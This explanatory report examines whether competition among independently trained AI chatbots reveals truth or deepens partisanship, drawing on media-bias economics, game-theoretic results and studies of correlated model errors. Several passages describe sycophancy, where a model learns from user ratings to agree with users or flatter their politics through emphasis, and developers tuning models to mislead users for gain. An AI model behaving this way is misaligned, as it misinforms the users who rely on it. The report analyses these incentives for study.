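# Can competition among independently trained AI models surface truth, or does it amplify partisanship?

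## What does it mean for AI models to compete over what is true?

AI models compete over what is true when systems from different developers give rival answers to the same question and a user, a judge, a market or a crowd of raters decides which answer prevails. These systems are the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Many people already ask them factual and political questions. About half of American adults reported using chatbots in a Pew Research Center survey, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Worldwide, 10% of consumers now use standalone chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier (cited in Liu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*).

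Some researchers expect rivalry between models to help. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that competition can reduce the bias any one model would spread when several models are about equally accurate overall but lean in different directions. Others fear that each political side will end up with its own model. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warn in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that building conservative alternatives to the mainstream chatbots will further polarize an information ecosystem already split into silos.

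The idea that competition surfaces truth long predates AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing even a false opinion deprives people of the clearer view of truth that comes from "its collision with error". In 1919, the US Supreme Court upheld twenty-year sentences for immigrants who had circulated leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in his dissent, which the National Constitution Center reprints under *Abrams v. United States*, that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Taken literally, that test would also pass popular falsehoods. Mill, however, conceded that free discussion often heightens sectarian feeling, and he expected it to help calm bystanders but do little for impassioned partisans.

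### How developers train a model, and what makes two models independent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, that generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. The model is therefore trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

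Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a scoring model, rate higher. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then generates new answers, and training shifts it towards the ones that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

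Raters' preferences only partly match the truth. In OpenAI's study of its InstructGPT models, which Türkoğlu summarises, about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers preferred the answers of a small model with preference training to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Preference training also cut the rate at which answers added unsupported information from 41% to 21%. In another experiment that Türkoğlu describes, extra training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation ratings but barely changed its score on a knowledge test. Brookings notes that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. Training on their ratings can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Developers also reward models for verifiably correct answers, a method that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*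 (2026) discusses alongside preference training, but disputed claims about elections can rarely be checked automatically.

Two models are independently trained if different developers built them in separate training runs. The raters, their instructions and the company's preferences all differ, but the raw text is often the same. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) names Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of billions of web pages, as a main source of pre-training data. Common Crawl supplies 85.3% of Dolma, one of the few large training collections published in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the detailed composition of their data private, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap. Independent training is therefore weak evidence that two models make different mistakes.

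Later adjustments can quickly make models' answers diverge. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic. The next day, a new version answering the same question named low fertility rates instead.

### Four forms of competition

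| Form | Who picks the winner | What wins |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose among models | Each user | Approval |
| Models argue before a judge | A person or another model | Persuasion |
| Models or people bet | The official outcome, through the market's rules | Profit |
| Writers propose notes and a crowd rates them | Raters, through a scoring rule | Approval from people who usually disagree |

The last column does not list accuracy. Each form rewards something else and produces accuracy only to the extent that the two go together. For example, after the US midterm elections of November 2026, people shared a bar chart comparing the 2022 results for the House of Representatives with projected counts for 2026. They wrote that it proved Democrats had got 20 million new votes out of nowhere. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rated the claim false because nobody had confirmed the figure and the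 results came from real voters' choices. The final count will show whether the figure is right, but no total can settle the suggestion of fraud by itself.

Suppose someone who has seen the chart asks a chatbot about it. The developer wins if the user picks its chatbot and keeps using it, and nothing in the exchange checks the answer against the count. A model that calls the numbers suspicious may keep a suspicious user longer than one that explains what a projection is. Accuracy helps a developer compete if users want it and can recognise it. Even wanting it may not be enough. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which political identity predicted people's choice of model even when the researchers paid for correct answers. Developers would have a better incentive if users tested every model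 on many questions before committing to one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case formally.

In a debate, one model defends the chart, another attacks it, and a judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems. As Collina and colleagues summarise it, each model's only goal is to win the verdict, and the hope is that honesty is the winning strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate suits the vote chart fairly well, because the attacker can point out that the 2026 bar shows projected counts, and the defender then needs a reply. But how closely persuasion tracks truth depends on the judge, since a made-up statistic that the judge can't check helps a debater as much as a real one.

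Traders in a prediction market don't need to persuade anybody. They trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. For example, if a contract pays $1 when the certified national vote for Democratic House candidates beats their 2022 total by at least 20 million, a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. A trader, human or AI, who has studied the returns and puts the chance at 5% can sell at 30 cents for an expected profit of 25 cents a contract, and such selling drives the price down. Traders can profit by reaching the right estimate before the price reflects it, but they can also profit by predicting how other traders will move the price and closing their positions before the count is final. The contract also settles only the size of the gain, so a certified gain of 20 million would trigger the full payout without showing that the votes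 came from nowhere.

Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes under misleading posts. Will Oremus of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026), explains that each proposed note is rated by users who have disagreed about related notes in the past. This type of scoring rule, called a bridging algorithm, favours content that people who usually disagree both rate helpful. The writer's reward is having the note displayed, so the rule encourages restraint. Under the vote chart, for example, "the 2026 bar shows projected counts" stands a better chance with Republican raters than "this is a lie". But either camp can also block an accurate note by withholding approval. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, found that 93.1% of false midterm claims had no Community Note, according to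 an AFP report cited in EconoTimes's *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). AFP did not explain the calculation, and the figure alone doesn't distinguish claims whose notes failed to win agreement from claims for which nobody wrote a note.

### Measuring success

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the winning answer matches a settled answer that people can later check. This works for a question about a vote total, but it is less useful for the questions that divide people most, because many of those have no settled answer.

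Models and markets often give probabilities, which are usually tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But in the 85 US Weather Bureau forecasts that Brier (1950) studied in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, it rained about half the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

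Brier's paper introduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. For example, a model might give four statements about an election probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If only the first two prove true, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is the average of those squares, 0.0375. A model that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25, as does one that claims complete certainty every time and gets three of the four right.

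Squaring the error removes any gain from exaggeration. If an event happens with true frequency p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. Brier warned that forecasters could not beat the system by stating only zeros and ones.

Good calibration alone is not worth much. It rained on three of the ten occasions in Brier's worked example, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecast scores 0.21. The real ones, which did distinguish wet periods from dry, score 0.095. (Brier's original formula counts rain and no rain separately, which doubles both figures.)

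Another measure is agreement across parties, meaning whether Democrats and Republicans accept the same answer. It can be used when the truth isn't settled, which makes it attractive for political questions, and a shared set of facts is valuable in an election. But people can agree on an error. Both parties might accept the unconfirmed figure of 20 million new votes, Republicans as evidence of fraud and Democrats as evidence of a landslide. Accuracy can also lower agreement if a correct count embarrasses one side and its supporters reject it.

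### Polarized equilibrium

In *The Market for News*, the economists Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) modelled how competition affects slant in newspapers. Two newspapers receive the same data, and each decides how far to slant its report. Readers prefer reports that are cheaper, less slanted, and closer to what they already believe. When all readers share a belief, both newspapers slant towards it, and competition lowers the price without making the reports more accurate. When beliefs differ, the newspapers divide the readership and slant in opposite directions.

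That second result is a polarized equilibrium, a stable state in which each side keeps its own slanted source and no source gains by moving towards accuracy. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) explains this stability by comparing newspapers to two sellers on a beach. If both stand in the middle, they can compete only on price, but if they move apart, each can charge nearby customers more because the other seller is a long walk away.

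Slant in this sense does not require a false statement. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and quotes a gloomy economist, while another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful strategist. Both reports would pass a fact-check, so a test that scored AI models only on the truth of their individual statements could miss a polarized equilibrium. A conscientious reader of both newspapers would get a fairly balanced picture, but the average reader in the model reads only one.

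This result may not carry over well to chatbots, because it depends on price competition, as Mullainathan and Shleifer acknowledge, and many people use chatbots for free. Chatbots can also become partisan in a way that newspapers can't. Developers can train a model on its users' ratings, so a model whose users mostly share a political leaning may drift without anyone deciding to slant it. The part of the argument about what readers want seems more likely to carry over. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's economic model, neither newspaper slants its reporting when readers want only information, whether or not those readers' beliefs differ.

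## When should competition reveal the truth in theory?

In some economic models, competition leads biased sources to reveal everything they know. In others, it makes each source more slanted than a monopolist would be. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, trace the difference to where the bias starts. Competition works well against bias that comes from the sources, such as an owner's politics, and less reliably against bias that the audience wants.

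The simplest argument for competition is statistical. A rational listener who receives enough independent, informative pieces of evidence will come to believe the truth. But ten newspapers that reprint one wire story supply only one piece of evidence, while a single newspaper could question ten witnesses and summarise what they said. A stronger argument for competition has to show that a company reveals more when it has a rival.

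### Sources that can hide evidence but not forge it

Gentzkow and Shapiro summarise a 1986 model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which interested parties try to influence a decision maker. The parties may withhold evidence but can't forge it. The truth always comes out if the decision maker hears from every party and if, whatever the truth is, at least one party prefers the decision maker to know it.

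The vote chart from the previous section shows why. Suppose the certified count puts the Democrats' gain at 8 million votes, and two partisan developers have that count. The first wants users to believe the gain was as large as possible, and the second wants them to believe it was as small as possible. If a user who consults both models believes the gain was 20 million, the second developer does better by having its model show the count. If the user believes it was 3 million, the first developer does better by showing it. Any wrong belief is either too high or too low, so one developer always has a reason to disclose the count, and only a belief in 8 million is stable.

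This works even for a trusting user who never wonders what a model has left out. With a single biased source, the user has to treat silence as a bad sign. Companies with excellent evidence will then show it, so users will suspect that a silent company's evidence is less than excellent. That gives companies with good evidence a reason to show theirs too, and so on until only those with the worst evidence stay silent. This process fails if the user doesn't know that the evidence exists.

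Language models can invent statistics and citations, so Milgrom and Roberts's argument covers only claims that the user can trace to something a model can't forge, such as a certified count. The argument also fails when all the competing sources want the user to believe the same falsehood. If a set of documents embarrassed both political parties equally, neither side's outlets would have a reason to publish it.

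In the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, US congressmen, most of them Republicans, took bribes for their votes. The *New York Sun* broke the story under the headline "The King of Frauds", while a Republican paper in Philadelphia headed its first report "Political Slanders". In the early weeks, people who read Republican papers were much less likely to learn the key facts. Yet those papers eventually reported as many of these facts as the Democratic ones and acknowledged how serious the bribery was. Gentzkow and Shapiro presume that the editors feared for their credibility, since some of their readers would learn the facts elsewhere. If so, competition informed even people who read only one side's papers.

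Competition also makes it more expensive for an outsider to silence every source. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's simplified version of a model by the economists Besley and Prat, a government would pay up to V in total to keep a story out of N newspapers, and a newspaper that printed it alone would earn R. Each newspaper therefore wants a bribe of at least R, but the government can offer each at most V/N. If V is 12 and R is 3, the government can silence four newspapers but not five. This limit may not apply to a government that threatens newspapers instead of paying them, because it doesn't have to carry out its threats if the newspapers comply.

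### Persuaders who choose what to find out

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence. In other models, persuaders decide what evidence to produce, as a drug company does when it designs a trial, but must report the result honestly. In a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gains 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions (2 if the defendant is guilty, 1 if innocent), and the defence lawyer gains only from acquittals (2 if the defendant is innocent, 1 if guilty).

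A prosecutor who ignores the defence lawyer produces no evidence, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict everyone. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor arranges an investigation that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is then equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and this judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge's average gain is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. Convicting everyone without evidence would yield the same 5/3, so the two opposed lawyers have given the judge no useful information.

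The result changes when the lawyers take each other into account. Under the defence lawyer's investigation, the prosecutor convicts only half of the guilty and averages 2/3. The prosecutor would convict all of the guilty and average 4/3 by producing evidence that settled every case. The defence lawyer would rather keep the judge confused but can't take back the prosecutor's evidence.

A persuader can add to what the judge knows but can't subtract what a rival has revealed, so competition tends to bring out more information. But *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. It identified a condition under which competition always reveals at least as much as collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. Roughly, each persuader must be able to supply any missing information alone. Two drug companies that can each run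 trials only on their own product don't meet this condition, because neither can fill the gaps in what the other reveals.

*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) reports a laboratory test with two senders who revealed information one after the other. Together they revealed more than a lone sender did, and the receivers earned more, but the senders still did not reveal all the information.

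### A market of misaligned models

Collina and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI models. Their game has one user and several developers. Each developer first fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its model responds to anything the user might say. In practice, a developer does this by training and releasing a model. The user then learns how the models behave, talks with them and chooses an action. The models have information the user lacks, and the user may also have information they lack.

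In this game, everyone's payoff, or utility, depends on the user's action and the true state of the world. Developers care about what the user does rather than about winning an argument, just as a drug company cares about what a doctor prescribes. The theorems describe Nash equilibria, in which no developer could gain by changing only its own conversation rules.

No single developer has to share the user's goals. Instead, some weighted average of the developers' utilities must come close to the user's utility. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for developer i's. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

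|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε is the alignment error. In geometric terms, the user's utility must lie near the convex hull of the developers' utilities, the region that contains all their weighted averages.

A doctor choosing between two drugs illustrates the condition. The doctor gains 1 from prescribing the right drug and nothing from prescribing the wrong one. Developers A and B share this interest in the patient, but each also gains 1.5 if the doctor prescribes its own drug.

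| Right drug | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's utility | Developer A's | Developer B's | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | A | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Developer A wants the doctor to prescribe drug A in every case, and developer B wants drug B in every case. Yet the average of their utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 0.75. The condition holds perfectly, with weights of one half each and an alignment error of zero. (Collina and colleagues keep utilities between 0 and 1. Dividing the whole table by 2.5 would do the same here without changing the argument.)

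Suppose each drug is right for half of patients and the doctor can't tell which patients need which. If only developer A's model is available, the developer does best by having it recommend drug A to everyone. The doctor has no better information, so follows the advice and is right half the time. Developer A averages a payoff of 2, compared with 1.75 if its model's advice were truthful.

Now developer B enters the market. If the doctor keeps prescribing drug A to everyone, developer B averages 0.5. A model that truthfully identified the right drug would raise that average to 1.75, so developer B releases one. Developer A loses 0.25 and cannot prevent this.

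Switching to the truth changes developer A's utility by −0.25 and developer B's by +1.25. The average change is 0.5, which is also the doctor's gain. The two are equal because the developers' average utility is the doctor's utility plus a constant. Whenever better information would help the doctor, at least one developer gains by providing it, so a misleading outcome can't last. The size of the bias doesn't matter, since bonuses of 150 would cancel just as bonuses of 1.5 do.

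But the biases must point in different directions. Suppose both developers gain 1.5 when the doctor prescribes drug A. Their utilities are then identical, so every weighted average equals the doctor's utility plus 1.5 for drug A and nothing for drug B. Subtracting a constant can't remove that difference. The best constant, 0.75, leaves an error of 0.75 in every case. Both models can recommend drug A to everyone, and neither developer gains by telling the truth.

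Honesty would also be stable in this case, because if both models told the truth, neither developer could mislead the doctor by changing only its own model. But competition no longer forces the developers to be honest, and both prefer the misleading outcome. Several models with the same lean may therefore protect users less than two models with opposite leans, so measurements of real models' political leanings matter.

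### What the theorems require

The first theorem of Collina and colleagues covers a user who consults all the models and makes the best use of their answers. It assumes that a single model with the user's goals could lead the user to the best action, for instance by revealing everything it knows. In every equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with that ideal model. The proof extends the drug example to any set of weights. The alignment error ε counts twice because the weighted average stands in for the user's utility both before and after a developer switches to the truth.

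Another theorem assumes less about the ideal model but restricts how the user behaves. In each round of conversation, the user honestly reports a current estimate of how good each action is. At the end, the user chooses an action at random with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is the action's estimated utility and λ measures how strongly the user favours actions with higher estimates.

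This theorem also requires the user's information and the models' information to be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable, as with two noisy readings of the same temperature but not two halves of a password. The user's utility then falls short of what full information would allow by at most the sum of 2ε, the logarithm of the number of actions divided by λ, and a term for estimation errors.

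That last term shrinks very slowly. Under the worst-case formula, a doctor choosing between two drugs would need more than 100 trillion rounds of conversation for a 95% chance that the estimates are within 0.1 of the correct values. Real conversations may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The third main theorem fits ordinary use better. The user evaluates every model, then uses only the one that gives the best results on average. Collina and colleagues compare this to an employer that signs a contract with one provider after a trial period. In every equilibrium, the user again comes within 2ε of the ideal model's results, and the theorem holds without any assumption about how information is spread between the user and the models. Any developer can win the user by offering the ideal model, and at least one would prefer to offer it if the user were doing worse than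 the bound.

All three results rely on strong assumptions about people and companies. Developers must reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game, and the user must draw correct conclusions from the models' responses. A user who picks a single model must also know how each one performs across all the questions that matter, which takes much more than trying each chatbot a few times. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised, and note that it may fit less well as models begin to change between conversations instead of following a fixed rule.

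### Does a real market meet the condition?

Opposed commercial interests can meet the condition, as in the drug example. Chance can also meet it. If every developer tries to match the user's goals and errs in its own random direction, the average of many models will be close to those goals. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models are enough. For two actions, two states, an alignment error of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, it gives 254. The formula also assumes that the models' errors are independent, so a handful of large developers training on overlapping data can't rely on chance.

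Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those ratings as the user's utility. They created 100 simulated developers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single developer. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, they used people's average ratings as the target, and the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1.

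Simple averaging did much worse, and on MovieLens it was less accurate than the best single simulated developer. This doesn't undermine the theorems, because the user never has to find the right weights. If those weights exist, the developers' incentives lead to the predicted result. A more serious limitation is that all 100 simulated developers were the same model with different instructions, so the tests show little about separately trained models.

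A test using the OpinionQA dataset is closer to this report's question. The dataset contains Pew Research Center survey questions on subjects such as race, gender and climate, with answers from individual Americans and nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each of several surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers as a combination of the models' answers. The best combination consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models. But the theorems require a small error for every action in every state, and these tests measured the average error, which can be small even when a combination fits someone badly on an important question.

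They also simulated the game in which the user picks one model, with up to six developers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, and in most cases adding a second developer raised it significantly.

### When users want different things

A real market serves many people with different goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extended the theory to this case and found that the outcome depends on whether developers can treat users differently. If developers can commit to a separate conversation rule for each user, as they can with a chatbot that has memory and user profiles, they compete separately for each user. Every user then does nearly as well as with an ideal model restricted to information that all the developers share. This result assumes that each developer's utility is roughly a sum of separate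 parts, one for each user, and that some weighted combination of the developers' parts for any given user comes close to that user's utility.

The guarantee can fail if each developer has to offer everyone the same model. For example, a developer might want doctors to know about an unapproved use of a drug but not want patients to try it. With a single model, the developer must inform both groups or neither, and may choose to inform neither. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing useful from the models. A new user with unusual goals can also make such a market fail for existing users, which doesn't happen when models are personalised.

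The guarantee holds again, under some further assumptions, if enough developers have goals that are combinations of their users' goals. In tests on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the errors for this stronger condition were about 40% larger than for the weaker one.

Personalisation helps in this theory because people judge a model by the decisions it helps them make. If they judged it by how pleasant its answers were, the same competition would reward a model that learned what each user liked to hear.

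### Readers who like confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer study people of this kind. In their model of newspapers, a reader's utility is

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of reading a newspaper, P is its price, and b is the reader's belief. The slant s is the gap between the reported news n and the underlying data. The reader's dislike of slant is χ, and the reader's taste for confirmation is φ. If all readers share the belief b, a newspaper pleases them most by reporting a weighted average of the data and b, with weights χ/(χ + φ) and φ/(χ + φ). When the two tastes are equally strong, the report falls halfway between the data and b.

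Competition doesn't change what newspapers report when readers share the same beliefs, but it makes the news less accurate when their beliefs differ. Suppose that readers' beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the data are zero on average. A monopolist that serves everyone slants its news towards 0, while two competing newspapers slant theirs towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's beliefs. Moving apart lets the newspapers charge higher prices, and up to those positions, this earns them more than they lose by giving up readers near the middle. If readers value accuracy and confirmation of their beliefs equally (χ = φ), competition adds about 0.56 to the average squared gap between the news people read and the data.

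Rivalry causes this extra slant. A single owner of two newspapers would also slant them differently, but not beyond the views of the most extreme readers. As the previous section noted, the part of the argument that rests on prices may not apply to free chatbots.

Someone who reads both newspapers can still recover the facts, because the newspapers slant stories only by leaving facts out. Suppose a story has five facts that flatter a government and five that embarrass it. One newspaper prints all the flattering facts and two of the embarrassing ones, and the other prints all the embarrassing facts and two of the flattering ones. Someone who reads both gets all ten. But if both newspapers leave out embarrassing facts, starting with the same ones, the second newspaper helps only if it leaves out fewer. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that diversity of beliefs among readers matters more for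 accuracy than competition does.

*News Consumption and Media Bias* presents another economic model, in which media bias may increase when more consumers are "conscientious", meaning that they want only the truth and cross-check to find it.

### When the facts come out later

People may also prefer a source that agrees with them because they think it is more accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a model they published in 2006 in which fully rational readers do this. Unlike the truth-seeking readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, these readers can't tell directly how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports seem plausible to them. For instance, someone who is sure that Elvis Presley is dead will reasonably distrust a newspaper that says he is alive.

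A small calculation shows how this creates slant. Suppose a user is 90% sure that an event didn't happen, and thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable (always right) or unreliable (right half the time). If the model answers that the event did happen, a user who takes the answer at face value lowers the probability that the model is reliable from 50% to 17%. If the model answers that the event didn't happen, the user raises that probability to 64%. So when there is good evidence that the event happened, a developer damages the model's reputation by letting it answer truthfully.

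Later feedback can reverse this incentive. If the user eventually learns that the event happened, the probability that a model is reliable falls to zero if it denied the event and rises to 67% if it reported it. In this example, honesty gives the better expected reputation if the user has more than a 5/12 (about 42%) chance of learning the truth.

Competitors can provide the feedback by exposing false answers. If each rival has an independent 25% chance of exposing a false answer, one rival isn't enough to make honesty the better strategy, but two are, because they raise the chance of exposure to about 44%. Gentzkow and Shapiro point to scandals over false reporting at the *New York Times* and CBS News, where senior editors or executives lost their jobs as a result.

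### Which assumptions separate the two predictions

Being exposed by a rival hurts a source only if its users care about accuracy. Readers who bought a newspaper to avoid certain facts have no reason to leave when a rival shows that it hid them. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to prevent outright distortion and the omission of major facts. They are less sure it will prevent subtle spin, which is harder to expose and often meant to entertain. A chatbot would be engaging in subtle spin if it flattered its users' politics through emphasis and tone without saying anything false.

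It also matters whether people compare sources. The decision maker in Milgrom and Roberts hears from every party, while the average reader in Mullainathan and Shleifer reads one newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro liken the second situation to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence. But people don't always have to consult several models at once. In the theorem about choosing one model, comparing the models thoroughly beforehand is enough. The Republican newspapers of the 1870s also seem to have responded to the minority of readers who would learn the facts elsewhere.

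The remaining difference is whether the truth becomes known. A certified count will eventually show if a model gave the wrong total for the vote chart, so a developer that cares about its reputation has a reason to get the total right. But a model can agree with its users for years about whether the result looks suspicious without anything happening that would prove it wrong.

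## How independent are separately trained models?

The last section's example assumed that each rival had an independent chance of catching a false answer. But separately trained models share many of their mistakes, and a rival can't expose a false answer if it gives the same one.

### Why a majority beats one voter

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. A majority of eleven such models is right 92% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more are added. Voting lowers accuracy when the models are usually wrong. If three models are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

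Shared errors limit the gain from majority voting. Suppose a popular misconception makes every model give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions, while on the rest each model is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each model still scores 70% overall, but a majority vote of three now scores 76.6%. Adding more models can't raise the score above 80%, because they would all still be wrong on the questions affected by the misconception.

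The effective number of models expresses this loss as a count:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates, such as forecasts of a vote total. If each estimate has error variance σ², the average of N estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Dividing σ² by that variance gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally precise.

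| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of 10 models | Effective number of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a million models are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide for votes on right and wrong answers, because it assumes averaging.

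### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. Two of its datasets come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford University's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. If models picked wrong options at random, they would agree 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% of the time on Helm. The actual averages were 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm.

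These agreement rates are not correlations, so they can't go into the formula. The third dataset comes closer to what the formula needs. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, so ten such models would be equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because judging a résumé is subjective and a single odd human rating would count as an error by every model.

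Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this may happen because different networks come to represent information in similar ways, as other work has found. There may be simpler causes too. Better models make fewer careless errors, so the questions they still miss may be the ones with a particularly tempting wrong option. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and accurate models that answer such a question correctly would all be marked wrong.

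Models from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for grading the rest, less accurate models scored higher than they should have, because the mistakes they shared with that model were counted as correct.

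Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

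The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is too strong, because the vote would help a lawyer who didn't know which model was best. Still, the vote was far less accurate than the roughly 98% expected from 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a correct guess 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group has the answer and voting fails to find it. A right answer somewhere in the group is of little use without a way to recognise it, such as a link to the statute.

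Some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received or to a court ruling issued after their training. Adding more models of the same kind would not supply the missing text, but a search might. When the researchers grouped models by their answers, the groups reflected ability more than developer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

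### Choosing models for their diversity

Combining models that differ as much as possible is an obvious remedy for this much overlap in errors. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim formed every possible team of three from pools of 20 to 30 models and compared each team's majority vote with its best member. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the vote beat the best member in only 404 of 4,060 teams (9.95%). It did so in 4.68% of teams on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents.

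In every one of these teams, another member correctly answered some question that the best member missed. But the other two members outvoted a correct best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one. This comparison favors the best member, since it is identified after the fact. When Kim chose the best member using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won more often, though still in no more than about 16% of teams.

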